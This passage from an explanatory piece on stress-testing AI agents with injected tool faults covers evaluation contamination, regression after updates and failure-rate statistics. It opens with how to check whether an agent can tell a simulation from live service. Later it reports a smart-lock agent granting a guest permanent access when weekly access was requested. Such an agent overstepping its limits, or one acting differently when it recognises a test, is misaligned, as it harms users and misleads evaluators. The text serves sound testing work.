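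A tester can check whether the model can tell the simulation from live service by showing it records from both, with personal details removed, and asking which are which. If it does no better than guessing, the simulation contains no signs that it can readily name. If it does better, the tester can fix whatever gives the test away, then repeat some of the perturbed runs and see whether the results change. Searching the trajectories for remarks such as "this looks like a simulation" is easier but finds only the suspicions the agent wrote down.

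### Agents trained on the same faults

A good result is also less informative if the agent has practised on the test's fault families. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 trajectories with injected tool failures, each followed by a recovery written by GPT-5. When a tool fails during use, the system also finds the most similar of more than 55 stored example failures and follows the recovery stored with it.

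With this method, one model, Gemma 3 12B, recovered from 89.86% of failures (89.68% in the paper's main table), up from 23.75%. But the failures injected in the test came from the same dataset as the training. The improvement would be real and valuable for an airline whose tools fail in those ways, though the result is much weaker evidence of how well the model would recover from other failures.

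Vuddanti and colleagues tried to test this by building a separate set of errors that weren't in the example bank, and they report that the models coped well. However, the recovery rates they give for all four models on unseen errors match the main results after rounding, so it isn't clear that they are separate measurements. Results on requests from another benchmark are more encouraging, with a rise from 22.80% to 86.09% for Gemma, though these runs still used the same simulator and automatic grader.

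Another experiment suggests that part of the full result came from matching each failure to a known one. Without the bank of examples, recovery fell by 15 to 31 points, depending on the model. Gemma's rate dropped to 61.4%, which is still far above 23.75%, so the training itself also taught the models something.

The booking agent's developers can cause the same problem without training anything. If they read the failed timeout runs and rewrite the prompt until those runs pass, they have tuned the agent to the timeout family. To detect this, the tester can hide a few families from the developers. If an update raises success by 30 percentage points on the familiar families and by five on the hidden ones, the larger gain mostly reflects that tuning. Comparing improvements is fairer than comparing success rates, because the hidden families may be harder. The tester can't know what the provider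 of a hosted model trained it on, which is a good reason to write new variants rather than rely on published ones.

### Changes after the test

Littlewood and Strigini describe predictions from past failures as a sophisticated form of extrapolation, which works only while the process stays the same. Even a repair puts earlier test results in doubt, because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

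Agents change often. The provider may replace a model without changing its name, and the airline may edit a prompt or a tool description. A single round of fixes can break a basic function, as happened with the food-ordering agent. Model rankings can also change with the scaffold, so test results from the old scaffold may not identify the best model for the new one.

A good record of harmless updates is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that it succeeds the next time is

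$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

By the same reasoning, after eight harmless updates to the booking agent, the ninth still has a 10% chance of doing damage. The tester therefore needs to repeat at least some of the perturbed runs after every change, starting with the faults that could cost customers money. Comparing 20 runs before a change with 20 after it will catch a collapse like the ordering agent's but will miss most smaller declines.

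### What the results are good for

Random perturbation can still be a good way to find bugs. Littlewood and Strigini describe stress testing of software as mainly "an aid in debugging", and a bug is real however the tester found it. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent that controls a smart lock to let a guest in once a week. The lock doesn't support weekly access, and the agent gave the guest permanent access instead. Even without knowing how often users make this request, a tester can see that the agent should have refused or asked.

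Perturbed runs are also good for comparing versions, because many of the problems with absolute rates affect both versions alike. If version B does better than version A in every family, it is better under any mix of those families. If the results are mixed, the better choice depends on how common each family is. For example, if B scores ten points higher than A on timeouts but five points lower on outdated prices, it is the better choice only if timeouts are more than half as common as outdated prices. A comparison can still mislead if one version was trained on the faults or recognises the test more often than the other.

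The tests can also show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found, but not how much worse it might be. If the agent fails in 12 of 20 fresh runs with a particular perturbation, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at least 39% under that perturbation, and therefore also in the worst case.

The runs have to be fresh because a search also selects perturbations whose runs failed by chance. If a tester tries 100 harmless perturbations, with five runs each, on an agent that fails in 10% of runs anyway, there is a 58% chance that at least one perturbation will show three or more failures. The tester would then report a failure rate of 60% or more for that perturbation, when the true rate is 10%.

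According to Strigini (2025), spelling out the probabilistic argument behind a reliability claim usually makes the claim more modest and shows what evidence is missing. For example, "the agent doesn't charge customers twice" becomes "fewer than 1% of runs with a lost payment reply end in a double charge, with 95% confidence, for this version and this task". Littlewood and Strigini mention respected practitioners who oppose such numbers for design faults because they invite self-deception. That is a risk if readers see the 1% without its conditions, but omitting the number would hide how little 300 runs can show.

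Kraishan's paper is a good example of reporting. Before collecting data, he checked every task to confirm that clean runs contained no fault, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that a corrupted value kept its type. He also reports the limit of 15 tool calls per trial and the two models he dropped after repeated rate-limit errors. He released the trajectories and the analysis code.

Every report should give the dates, the versions of the model and scaffold, the faults planned and fired, and any practice the agent or its developers had with the same families. The rest depends on how readers will use the results:

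| Use | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Finding a defect | The exact perturbation, what the agent did, the number of failures in fresh runs, and whether clean runs fail in the same way |
| Comparing versions | Clean and perturbed success rates for both versions in each family, with intervals for the differences |
| Bounding a rare failure | The number of runs and failures, the bound and its confidence level, the tasks and mix of faults it covers, and the share of such failures that the check detects |
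| Estimating the rate in service | Where the frequencies come from, the weights, how much of the estimate depends on a few failures, and which conditions had no runs |
| Describing the worst case | How the tester searched, how many perturbations the search tried, and the result of the worst one in fresh runs, labelled as a lower limit |
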